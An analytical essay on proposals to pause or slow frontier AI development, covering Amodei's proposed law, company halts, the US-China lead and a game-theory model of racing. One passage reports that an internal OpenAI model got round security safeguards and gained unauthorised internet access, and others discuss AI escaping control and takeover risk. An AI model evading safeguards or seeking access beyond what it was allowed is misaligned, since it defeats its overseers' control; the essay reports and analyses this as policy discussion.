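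Altman became more specific on 30 November, when he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future* (OpenAI, 2026). They consider it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", but want limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They propose that the limits change over time and that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI companies to agree on these limits.

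In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) called this "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". He has a point about the first proposal, since a limit that can always move and has no number attached does not yet stop anything. The second is more substantial because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If someone specified what counted as sufficient and a developer couldn't show it, development would have to stop at that threshold. This is similar in structure to the conditional prohibition that the Future of Life Institute wants, except that the institute would forbid superintelligence from the outset.

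### The law Amodei wants

Amodei published Part 2 of his essay on the same day as Altman and Brockman's. It outlines a US law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** A company assesses the risks each time it begins to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or use inside the company.
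3. **Embedded evaluators.** The first step of the September plan becomes compulsory.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company waits before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** The government blocks the training or deployment of models that reach set levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

In June Amodei had proposed giving the government power over releases. The new outline extends that power to companies' internal work, which matters because a model can attack other computers or help build its successor before it is released. Amodei objects to a general halt imposed in advance, but his fifth principle could still lead to a general halt. If a model reached a threshold and safety had not kept up, the government would halt its training, and if no company could meet the standard, all frontier development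 in America would stop.

Amodei adds in a parenthesis, where Part 2 calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. So he thinks Anthropic, at least, could stop, but he doesn't think it needs to, because he believes careful developers can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this without really arguing for it. The claim is also hard to take on trust because Evan Hubinger has admitted that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

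### How the speed limit would work

The most original part of the law is the waiting period. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, and would let a qualified agency lengthen it substantially. Anthropic is trying a shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though its safety and security staff can use it straight away.

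A fixed waiting period slows AI development proportionally more as development gets faster. Suppose a company uses each model to help build the next, but has to wait 14 days before it can start using a new one. If nothing else happens during the wait, and each model takes 180 days to build, the wait adds only 8% to the time between generations. If AI could build its successor in 14 days, the same wait would halve the speed. The wait also limits the number of generations per year, however fast AI becomes, to about 26 with a 14-day wait and about four with a 90-day wait. A waiting period can therefore delay companies only slightly at present and still restrain full self-improvement.

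In practice it would restrain them less than this, because the company can keep doing research with its previous model during the wait. The words "significantly greater capabilities" also leave a loophole, since a company could train a series of models, each only slightly better than the last, and never have to wait. Evaluators inside the company might notice, but they would need a rule for adding up the small improvements. They would also have to tell safety research from capabilities research, and Pachocki's automated alignment researcher shows how similar those can be.

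Lifland estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days, beginning in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months if it applied to every improved model, which he calls a generous assumption. It would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With a 14-day wait, the delays would be about two and four weeks. These are medians, and they are very uncertain. The longer wait would provide less than half of the extra year that Amodei considers the lower end of what would be useful. The rest would have to come from an agency that lengthened the wait or from the fifth principle.

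Lifland has doubts about the fifth principle too. He would rather cap the compute that companies can spend on AI research. Officials can measure compute, but someone has to judge whether a model's safety has kept up with its abilities, and Lifland thinks the science of risk assessment is too immature to prevent disputes over that judgement. He still wants the government to have the power to block a model, because he trusts the companies' judgement even less.

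### What the companies did

OpenAI has halted some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards a model for good results, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. An internal model had got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

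The September halt counts in OpenAI's favour because it began two weeks after Pachocki promised that the company would hold back when necessary. It also shows that a leading company can stop its most important work for 11 days and survive. But OpenAI halted in response to a specific failure and restarted once it had dealt with it. Such a halt resembles closing a factory after an accident more than giving the rest of the world time to catch up.

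Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's measures. The company delayed pre-training from November to January at the earliest, and paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. It also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to security and alignment, and is moving more than 100 others, including some of the most senior. The delay gains little by itself, so moving staff may matter more, because they don't improve the models while they are away.

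There is little sign in the public record that frontier development slowed after the companies' leaders agreed that it should. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days. Hassabis had endorsed slowing down in September, but by 18 November his company had released four models in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Releasing a model doesn't break any of Amodei's principles if the model passes its tests, and the companies had trained some of these models before he wrote.

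METR examined Anthropic and found the opposite over a longer period. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely thanks to AI. Most of that acceleration probably came before September. METR knew this only because Anthropic had opened its records and let its staff give interviews, as Amodei had asked every company to do.

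### Too little, say people who want a halt

Olle Häggström estimated how long the 14-day waits might delay disaster. He assumed that Anthropic would build six more generations of Claude before losing the power to stop it, and that no progress would happen during the waits. The total delay would then be 6 × 14 = 84 days, and Häggström considers the assumptions optimistic. He is angriest that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everybody but will not adopt the longer wait alone. He argues that a company that might destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do.

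In his defence, Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. On Häggström's assumptions, six waits of 75 days would delay Anthropic by 450 days, which is longer than its lead. On Lifland's assumptions, a wait of 60 to 90 days would set it back two to five months, which might put it behind OpenAI or Google but would probably leave it ahead of its Chinese rivals. So the fear of losing to other American companies explains the choice of 14 days better than the fear of authoritarian states does.

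Amodei would say that losing to competitors matters for safety as well. He calls his strategy a "race to the top", in which a careful company at the frontier sets standards that its competitors feel they have to match. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm is too great, because other companies copy the race to superintelligence as well as the safety practices. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can lead on safety from second place.

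Lifland disagrees more deeply about what a slowdown within the United States can achieve. He thinks safety work needs many years, far longer than the American lead, so only an agreement with China could provide enough time. Global coordination was one of the three steps in September, but Lifland notes that Part 2 seldom mentions it.

### Self-interest

Other critics doubt Amodei's motives. Anthropic raised $81 billion on 19 November in the largest public share sale ever. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters that day to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and that Jacob Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*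 (The Straits Times, 2026) described the gap between 14 days and 60 to 90 days as a sign of investor pressure.

When Amodei announced the delay 11 days after the listing, Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%. The restraint may have been good publicity, or investors may have been reacting to unconfirmed rumours, which had spread over the weekend, that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Either way, investors evidently didn't think a six-week delay would do the company much harm.

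Amodei's own words also invite suspicion. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If everyone slows down together, the leading developer keeps its lead for longer, and in November that was Anthropic. Huxiu's commentary makes a similar complaint on behalf of China, arguing that a country that slows down while it is behind will never catch up, and that international standards and audits would entrench the American companies' position in law.

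The contents of the proposed law somewhat weaken these suspicions. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would burden Anthropic and spare smaller rivals. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect a company sued for causing harm. A company writing a law to suit itself would probably have asked for the opposite on both points. A limit on the frontier alone would also help China catch up. The complaint is fair about the tighter chip export controls that Amodei wants alongside the law, which would keep China behind. He says openly that he wants the United States to stay ahead, and this suits Anthropic too.

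### Who should decide the pace

David Karpf objected that even a sincere executive might be the wrong person to set the speed of a whole industry. Amodei has partly answered this by asking for a law and an agency that could overrule him. But until Congress passes such a law, Anthropic alone decides how long it waits, which models count as advancing the frontier, and when its safety work is good enough to resume. Amodei describes the measures as experiments, so the company can also end them.

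The Toda Peace Institute, which studies international conflict, objects that Amodei gives too large a role to democracies. It argues that if the risks are as great as he says, governance must extend beyond one coalition. It wants the United Nations General Assembly to begin work on verification before the next major advance in AI, with the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks helping to set the standards. A body that represents more than one coalition would have the authority to certify the most dangerous systems and, if necessary, restrict them.

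That would be fairer to the many countries that have no frontier company but would suffer if such a company lost control of its AI. It would also involve far more governments than Amodei's plan, and he already worries that Congress alone moves too slowly to keep up with AI.

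## The objection that a pause hands rivals the lead

In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI companies in democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. He expected those projects to take risks with alignment that American companies were working to prevent. Even if the projects avoided disaster, he thought they would be able to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

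Many opponents of a pause would not give up any of the existing lead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the race argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays in which he considered AGI plausible by 2027. He argued that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's military advantage over Iraq in 1991. He also thought a comfortable lead would make AI safer, because a country in a close race has no time for caution.

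Recursive self-improvement could make even a lead of a few months matter. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer works three times as fast once AI automates its research, and that its rival reaches the same stage seven months later. By then the leader has made 21 months of progress at the old pace, so its lead has tripled just as AI becomes powerful enough to matter militarily. If the leader had paused for a year shortly before that stage, the rival might have got the speedup first.

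The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, quotes the security analyst Dmitri Alperovitch predicting that whoever has the best models and infrastructure will probably win "the 21st century". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* that President Trump took much the same view when he rejected the executives' call to slow down.

Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that there are two ways to win, reaching superintelligence first or publishing the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China already leads in the second. People downloaded Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model, three billion times in six months, and Leavy expects this to give China great influence in the developing world. That is a real commercial advantage, but it has little to do with a pause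 at the frontier. American companies could publish weaker models during such a pause, and the law that Amodei outlined in November would cover only companies at or near the frontier.

### Pauses that bind only some developers

The objection applies to a unilateral pause. A joint pause that the United States and China both kept would preserve the American lead. That should appeal to American hawks, but it gives China a reason to refuse.

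Campaigning for a worldwide pause could also produce a partial one. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, raised this concern in 2023, although he saw a more than 10% chance that AI would transform the world within a few years and wrote that the world would pause if the decision were his. He feared that some countries would ban large training runs and researchers would move to countries that still allowed them. He also worried that a ban might not cover chip production or better algorithms, so that progress would resume at extraordinary speed when the ban ended and the international race would become more intense. If enforcement was weak, cautious people would leave AI development to the careless.

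Karnofsky thought it would probably be good for America to pause alone by passing a law against training runs larger than those of the best existing models, if the law had broad public support and lasted until scientists could show that the risks were limited. He thought so even without progress on international enforcement, because the law would show other countries how seriously America took the danger. He opposed a pause by executive order that the next president would probably cancel. He had little confidence in either judgement. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

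His distinction makes a short unilateral pause look worse than a long one in one respect, because rivals can wait out six months. A law with no end date might persuade them that the United States is committed to pausing, but if it doesn't, the long pause risks far more of the lead.

### What a pause would do to a seven-month lead

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that from 2023 to the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months. The gap stayed between four and 14 months. Epoch combines many test results into a single index. For each day, it measures how long ago the best American model last scored about the same as the best Chinese model did that day.

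Suppose the United States stops all frontier development and China does not. The American lead shrinks by the length of the pause multiplied by the fraction of its usual pace that China maintains. If China keeps its full pace, a six-month pause cuts a seven-month lead to one month. If China slows to half its pace because it has less to learn from, the same pause leaves four months. The half is an invented figure, but it shows how much the remaining lead depends on China's pace.

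| What China does during the pause | After six months | After twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its usual pace | US ahead by 1 month | China ahead by 5 months |
| Slows to half pace at once | US ahead by 4 months | US ahead by 1 month |
| Keeps its pace until level, then slows to half | US ahead by 1 month | China ahead by 2.5 months |

The case in which China slows at once is probably too favorable to the United States. In AEI's account, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute describes how Chinese developers create accounts, question American models on a huge scale and collect the answers for distillation. A pause would not withdraw the models America had already released, so China could keep learning from them until it had nearly caught up. After that it would have nobody to copy, so the last row seems the most realistic.

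A shortage of chips would also make it hard for China to lead. American export controls on chipmaking equipment raise the cost of producing chips at the scale that frontier training needs, and the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, according to Epoch AI. A company can partly compensate by using its chips more efficiently. Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek came close to OpenAI on some tests with a fraction of the training compute. But China already had these handicaps when it was seven months behind, so they are no reason to expect it to slow further while it is still catching up. They might matter more once it reached the frontier and had to run the failed experiments itself.

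The example also assumes that all American AI work stops, which few people propose. If research continued, as it did during Anthropic's six-week delay in pre-training, the United States would lose less of its lead.

On the average figure, the United States could pause completely for six months and probably stay just ahead, but it would probably lose its lead if it paused for a year. With a lead of four months, a six-month pause would put a rival that kept a steady pace two months ahead. With a lead of 14 months, the United States would still be two months ahead after a year-long pause.

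### How big the gap is now

Estimates from 2026 differ on how far Chinese models trail the frontier. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 in April and judged it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which include nearly all the leading Chinese ones, had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

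On 16 July, the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model beat the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reported that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up.

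Other assessments rated the same model lower. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi, estimated that it was at least four months behind, with six as his best guess. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, found it "significantly below" the latest frontier models at cyberattacks in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to The Decoder, UK AISI had earlier estimated the gap for open models at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025.

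The latest estimate, by contrast, is a possible gap of up to nine months. Ahmed (2026) gave it on 27 November in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, a news analysis for Tom's Hardware, and attributed the gap to chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation, among other things. If the crackdown contributed, that supports the idea that China slows when it can learn less from American models, though nobody can separate its effect from that of the export controls. A range of four to nine months seems fair for 2026, so seven months is still a reasonable figure for the worked example.

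Measuring a lead in months can be misleading, though, because AI may advance further in one month than in another. At the end of 2025 no Chinese model had surpassed OpenAI's o3, which was eight months old, and the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 9 points on Epoch AI's index. In early 2026 the gap between closed and open-weight models was four months but still 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At the rate of 14 points a year that Epoch measured from September 2024, four months would have amounted to less than 5 points. So the gap had shrunk in time but hardly in ability, probably because the frontier was moving faster. Mowshowitz made the same point about Kimi K3, writing that "the months are denser now".

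Percentages are even less helpful. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) put the American lead at 2.7% in April. In October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3% and called that the lowest on record, so the two were presumably measuring different things. Two models with similar test scores can also differ greatly in what they can do. Still, the American lead has stayed small even though, by the Stanford figures, America had 23 times as much private investment in AI as China. This counts somewhat against the idea that America could pull safely ahead by racing harder.

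### When stopping serves a country's own interest

A country that keeps its lead might still lose control of the AI it builds. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choices, to examine when that danger would make it rational for a state to stop.

Roussel and colleagues model two states that each choose to race towards superintelligence or to pause. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets 1 − *W*, where *W* runs from 0 (winning brings no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). If either state loses control of its AI, both get −*C*. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but a racer that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of experts. A state that pauses and wins never loses control.

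A state's expected payoff is

*p*[*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + (1 − *p*)[*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

where *p* is its chance of winning, *s* is the chance that it keeps control if it wins, and *r* is the same chance for its rival. Both *s* and *r* are 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races.

Take two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. In the model, a racer then beats a pausing rival about 82% of the time. If *C* is 4, its payoff is about 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 4), or 0.20. Working out the other cases in the same way gives one state's payoffs as follows:

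| This state | Its rival | *C* = 1 | *C* = 4 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Races | Pauses | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.53 |
| Pauses | Races | 0.06 | −0.31 | −1.04 |
| Races | Races | 0.28 | −0.18 | −1.08 |

When *C* is 1, each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so both race, even though both would be better off if neither did. This is the prisoner's dilemma that critics of a pause have in mind. When *C* is 4, each state does best by copying the other, so neither has a reason to start racing if both are pausing, or to stop if both are racing, unless they can stop together. This is a coordination problem, which trust and diplomacy could solve. When *C* is 10, each state does better by pausing whatever its rival does. For these evenly matched states, the prisoner's dilemma gives way to the coordination problem when *C* is about 1.6, and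 pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does when *C* is about 8.9.

Someone who thinks losing control means extinction will probably put *C* far above 10, because extinction is much worse than losing a race. But even at 10, a state that pauses alone gains very little, getting −1.04 instead of −1.08. Its rival will probably still build the AI, so the chance of catastrophe falls only from 15% to about 12%. The model therefore supports a joint pause much more strongly than a unilateral one.

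A smaller prize makes pausing easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the prisoner's dilemma ends when *C* reaches about 0.8, and pausing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does when *C* reaches about 5.9. More doubt about whether superintelligence is possible has a similar effect, because a state that races is less sure of winning. Short timelines probably reduce that doubt and so make a pause harder, since governments will find superintelligence more believable as it gets closer. But short timelines could also make a pause easier if the systems that make superintelligence look close also make losing control look worse.

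When one state is well ahead, the two states' incentives can differ. With a gap of 0.2 on the scale that Roussel and colleagues use, and the other settings as in the table, the leader does better to pause, even against a racing rival, once *C* passes about 1.4. The follower keeps racing against a paused leader until *C* reaches about 3.6. Between those values, the leader stops and the follower tries to overtake it, as critics of a unilateral pause fear. Roussel and colleagues give no way to convert months into their scale, so we can't use the model to determine whether seven months is enough to produce this result.

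### What the model leaves out

Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several simplifications in their model. It has only two states, and more would probably make a pause harder. Each state chooses once, although real governments could watch each other and change course. Neither can choose to continue developing AI but more carefully, which is roughly what Amodei wants. The two agree about how bad losing control would be, and each acts as a single decision-maker that faces no elections. The race ends when one state builds superintelligence, although in reality the other might go on to build its own.

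Two other assumptions matter as much. A state that "pauses" in this model can still win, and has an even chance if its rival pauses too. The model also assumes that a pause would solve the safety problem. Its "pause" is therefore closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a halt.

The model also uses one number for both how dangerous racing is and how much speed it gains, so a government that thinks racing is nearly safe must also think it is hardly faster. Real governments may think racing is both safe and fast. If the racer keeps its 82% chance of beating a pausing rival but both states put the risk of losing control at 1%, racing remains the better choice until *C* reaches about 38, and pausing unilaterally becomes worthwhile only above about 170. A government could therefore agree that losing control would be terrible and still race because it thinks that outcome is unlikely.

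For this reason, evidence about what governments believe matters more than the exact payoffs. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, and cite the 2023 open letter, American polls, Britain's AI summit and the new national safety institutes. Most of that evidence comes from Western countries, and public polls are weak evidence of what leaders will do. Two of the seven authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for the prohibition that the paper defends as feasible. Still, they claim only that the conditions for a moratorium may be closer than people assume, and concede that the room for one currently appears limited.

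### A lead in what, and who would control it?

Stefan Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he thinks people who warn of a Chinese lead seldom explain what China would lead in, by how much or for how long. A country could have the best model for mathematics while its rival had better robots, drones or cyber defences. According to the Stanford figures, China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate. Bauschard also cites estimates that America has more than ten times as many data centres as China.

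He wants people who make this argument to name a specific gap in ability. For example, if China could attack American infrastructure in ways that American systems couldn't detect or repair, it would have a serious advantage regardless of who led a general ranking. The British and American test of Kimi K3's ability to carry out cyberattacks is closer to what he asks for than an estimate of the lead in months, and it showed China further behind than that week's headlines did.

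Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. A lead of a few months probably won't settle the balance of power if AI remains a tool that needs factories, energy and trained soldiers. If AI becomes so powerful that none of those things matter, the country that built it is much less certain to stay in control of it, and a lead wouldn't help a country that had lost control.

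Amodei has in mind a middle case, in which AI might be powerful enough to win a war and still obey its owners. He believes that careful developers can keep control, so he considers this case likely and the race worth running. Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction whoever builds powerful AI first, so they think nobody would win. Much of the disagreement over rivals therefore depends on how likely a developer is to keep control, which better estimates of the gap with China won't settle.

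Some people reply that winning the race might be worthless because they doubt anyone would keep control of the AI. But if China's AI escaped, it would endanger Americans too, and an American pause would not prevent that. The reply therefore doesn't show that stopping alone would make anyone safe.

A large lead might also be dangerous. Bauschard cites a 2025 FP Analytics report which warned that if Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent. Anthropic, however, argued in May 2026 that democracies are most likely to engage China successfully on AI safety when they are well ahead. Both could be true at different times, since a moderate lead might persuade China to negotiate, but China might prefer to act if the lead looked about to become permanent.

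### What China's leaders believe

The race argument assumes that China would carry on if the United States stopped, and that China is pursuing the same goal. There is reason to doubt the second assumption. Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology policy, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI throughout the economy, in fields such as manufacturing, health care and education, and were not aiming for AGI. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, draws a similar contrast between an American bet on AGI and a Chinese plan to spread AI through industry.

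Chinese companies may not want to pause. Roussel and colleagues report that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that when American executives called for a slowdown in September, Chinese state media described it as an attempt at containment.

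If Chan is right, China's leaders might agree fairly easily to a ban limited to superintelligence, since they would give up little that they want. An American pause would also be less likely to end with China building superintelligence first. But leaders who are not thinking much about superintelligence may not fear it either, and they could change their minds about its value once it looked close. China also doesn't have to aim for AGI to catch up with a front-runner that has stopped.

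A government's actions would be better evidence here than its public statements, because it may gain by sounding more frightened or more relaxed than it is. If China gathered its scarce chips into one secret project to build the most capable model possible, that would strongly support the critics of a pause. If it stopped one of its own companies from training or publishing a model because the model seemed dangerous, and accepted a real loss of competitiveness, that would suggest it feared losing control enough to make a joint pause possible.

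A government's willingness to accept inspectors would be especially informative. Finke notes that governments that thought the risk of nuclear war unacceptable accepted international inspections they might otherwise have considered too expensive or intrusive. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher. Chinese or American leaders who thought the risk from superintelligence was similar would have a strong reason to let inspectors into their data centres, while leaders who put it at 1% and expected to win the race would have very little reason to do so.

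## The objection that the moment to pause has passed

Even a joint pause that China kept would be pointless if it could no longer prevent anything. Some people believe this, but they mean different things when they call a pause too late:

- The technical claim is that AI already speeds up AI research, and that nobody can recall the methods and models that developers have published.
- The economic claim is that companies and governments have staked so much on AI that they can no longer afford to stop.
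- The political claim is that no government can now act before the decisive moment.

Prakash Narayanan, who co-hosts a programme about AI, makes the economic claim in The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM Highlights* (2026). (He is not the Arvind Narayanan who criticised the 2023 letter.) He also largely makes the political claim, since he thinks the money involved means policymakers no longer control the decision. The technical claim has few outright defenders. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback and recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, holds a conditional version. According to the summary in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), theft could make it impossible to slow down later if companies keep improving their methods while their security is weak.

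### Research that agents do alone

The most detailed figures on automated research come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models.

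If the odds of success kept growing at the same rate for another seven months, agents would finish about 71% of the shorter tasks and 66% of the longer ones by May 2027. That would be very fast progress, but agents would need more than a high success rate on single tasks to do research on their own. If each result were independent, an agent that succeeds 46% of the time would complete five tasks in a row only about 2% of the time, and one that succeeds 71% of the time would do so about 18% of the time. These figures are probably too low, because real agents can notice a failure and try again, but they show why people still have to check the work and decide what to do next.

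People also limit how much agents can speed up research. If agents did 46% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.9 times as fast. To make it ten times as fast, agents would have to do 90% of the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that agents did more coding and ran more experiments between January and August but rarely did high-level planning. OpenAI still describes people as central to AI development, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026).

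Fast automation is a good reason to think that time is short, but weak evidence that nobody can stop. OpenAI's agents run on computers that OpenAI controls, and the company halted its most advanced training for 11 days in September. Automation could even make a halt easier in one respect, because agents stop working when somebody switches off the data centre, unless someone has copied their weights, while human researchers can take what they know to another company or country. But a halt can't undo what the agents have already discovered, so any better training method they had found would still be available when work resumed.

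Some observers doubt that automated research will lead to runaway progress. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, accepts that AI is improving AI but argues that this won't lead to a sudden takeoff. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, is sceptical too. If they are right, a pause is less urgent but also much less likely to come too late.

### Models that nobody can recall

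Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released, so it matters how soon such models catch up with the best closed ones. Epoch AI puts the average lag for 2026 at four months. The investor Zach Bratun-Glennon gives about the same figure and thinks the gap is closing, according to The Cognitive Revolution's show notes. If that lag holds, by about April 2027 anyone will be able to download a model roughly as capable as the best closed models of early December 2026. A halt could prevent this only if it bound the developers of open-weight models as well as the American companies with closed ones.

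The gap measures how long governments have before a new ability spreads beyond recall, but it doesn't show whether a dangerous ability has already spread. Kimi K3, for example, was still well behind the frontier at cyberattacks. If closed models keep reaching dangerous abilities first, governments will still have a very short time, about four months on average, to stop anyone from publishing a model with the same abilities.

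Theft could remove even those four months. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports Christiano's claim that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got inside both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He said they reached the workplace chat service Slack or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to take most of the companies' work on algorithms. He thinks repairing the security would take at least months, possibly 6 to 12. Until then, he wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms, because a rival could steal any improvement and nobody could undo the theft. He admits few people share this view.

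### Money already committed

Narayanan concluded that "the pause arguments are done, basically." He dated the economic point of no return to early 2026, around the start of the war with Iran, and argued that President Trump had been counting on growth from AI to offset the economic damage from tariffs and the war. He estimated, without giving a source, that AI investment was adding 0.5% to 0.7% to the American economy, enough to keep it going while consumers struggled. Companies had already signed deals for the next two to three years, so he thought politicians could still restrict construction from 2029 but not before.

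By late October, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). The total includes data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI.

With that much at stake, companies would fight a halt, and a halt that left data centres empty would do great economic damage. But owners can use data centres to run existing models instead of training new ones. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre that would earn $3 billion a year with new models and $2 billion with existing ones (invented figures). The $10 billion is already spent, so a halt would cost the company $1 billion a year.

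Narayanan's co-host, Nathan Labenz, proposed a pause of roughly this kind. He would stop only the scaling up of frontier training and let construction and the use of AI continue. Stopping the scaling would free computing power for customers. He thought the models available in September could drive productivity growth for at least another year. Tom Reed's summary of another podcast contains a similar argument, that people have barely begun to use current models and could spend years finding value in them.

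The weak point in Labenz's reply is that gains for customers may not be enough for investors. Narayanan thinks OpenAI and Anthropic need to grow by 200% to 300% in the next year or "the entire stack of cards collapses". If so, even a narrow pause could bring down share prices and perhaps cause a recession. But a government could easily stop an industry that collapses when growth slows. Narayanan has given a reason why politicians would not want to stop it, but not a reason why they couldn't. Anthropic's shares also rose after it announced its six-week delay, which is some evidence that investors can tolerate restraint.

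The forum essay *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever* (wolajacy, 2026) opposes a pause for the opposite reason. It argues that AI progress depends on investors' momentum, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter" from which the industry might struggle to recover. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) considers a very long stop unlikely, because people would not forget about such a valuable technology. Whichever is right about the recovery, wolajacy's argument undermines the claim that AI investment has become unstoppable.

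### Whether any government could act in time

Narayanan's political argument was that campaigners were pressing the wrong companies. He thought OpenAI and Anthropic might agree to pause, but Meta and Elon Musk's xAI would not. xAI was behind, had plenty of computing power and was building more. Narayanan also expected Musk to defend the training and release of models as free speech. Labenz conceded that binding those two companies would probably take government action, though he hoped a sacrifice by the leading companies might help bring it about.

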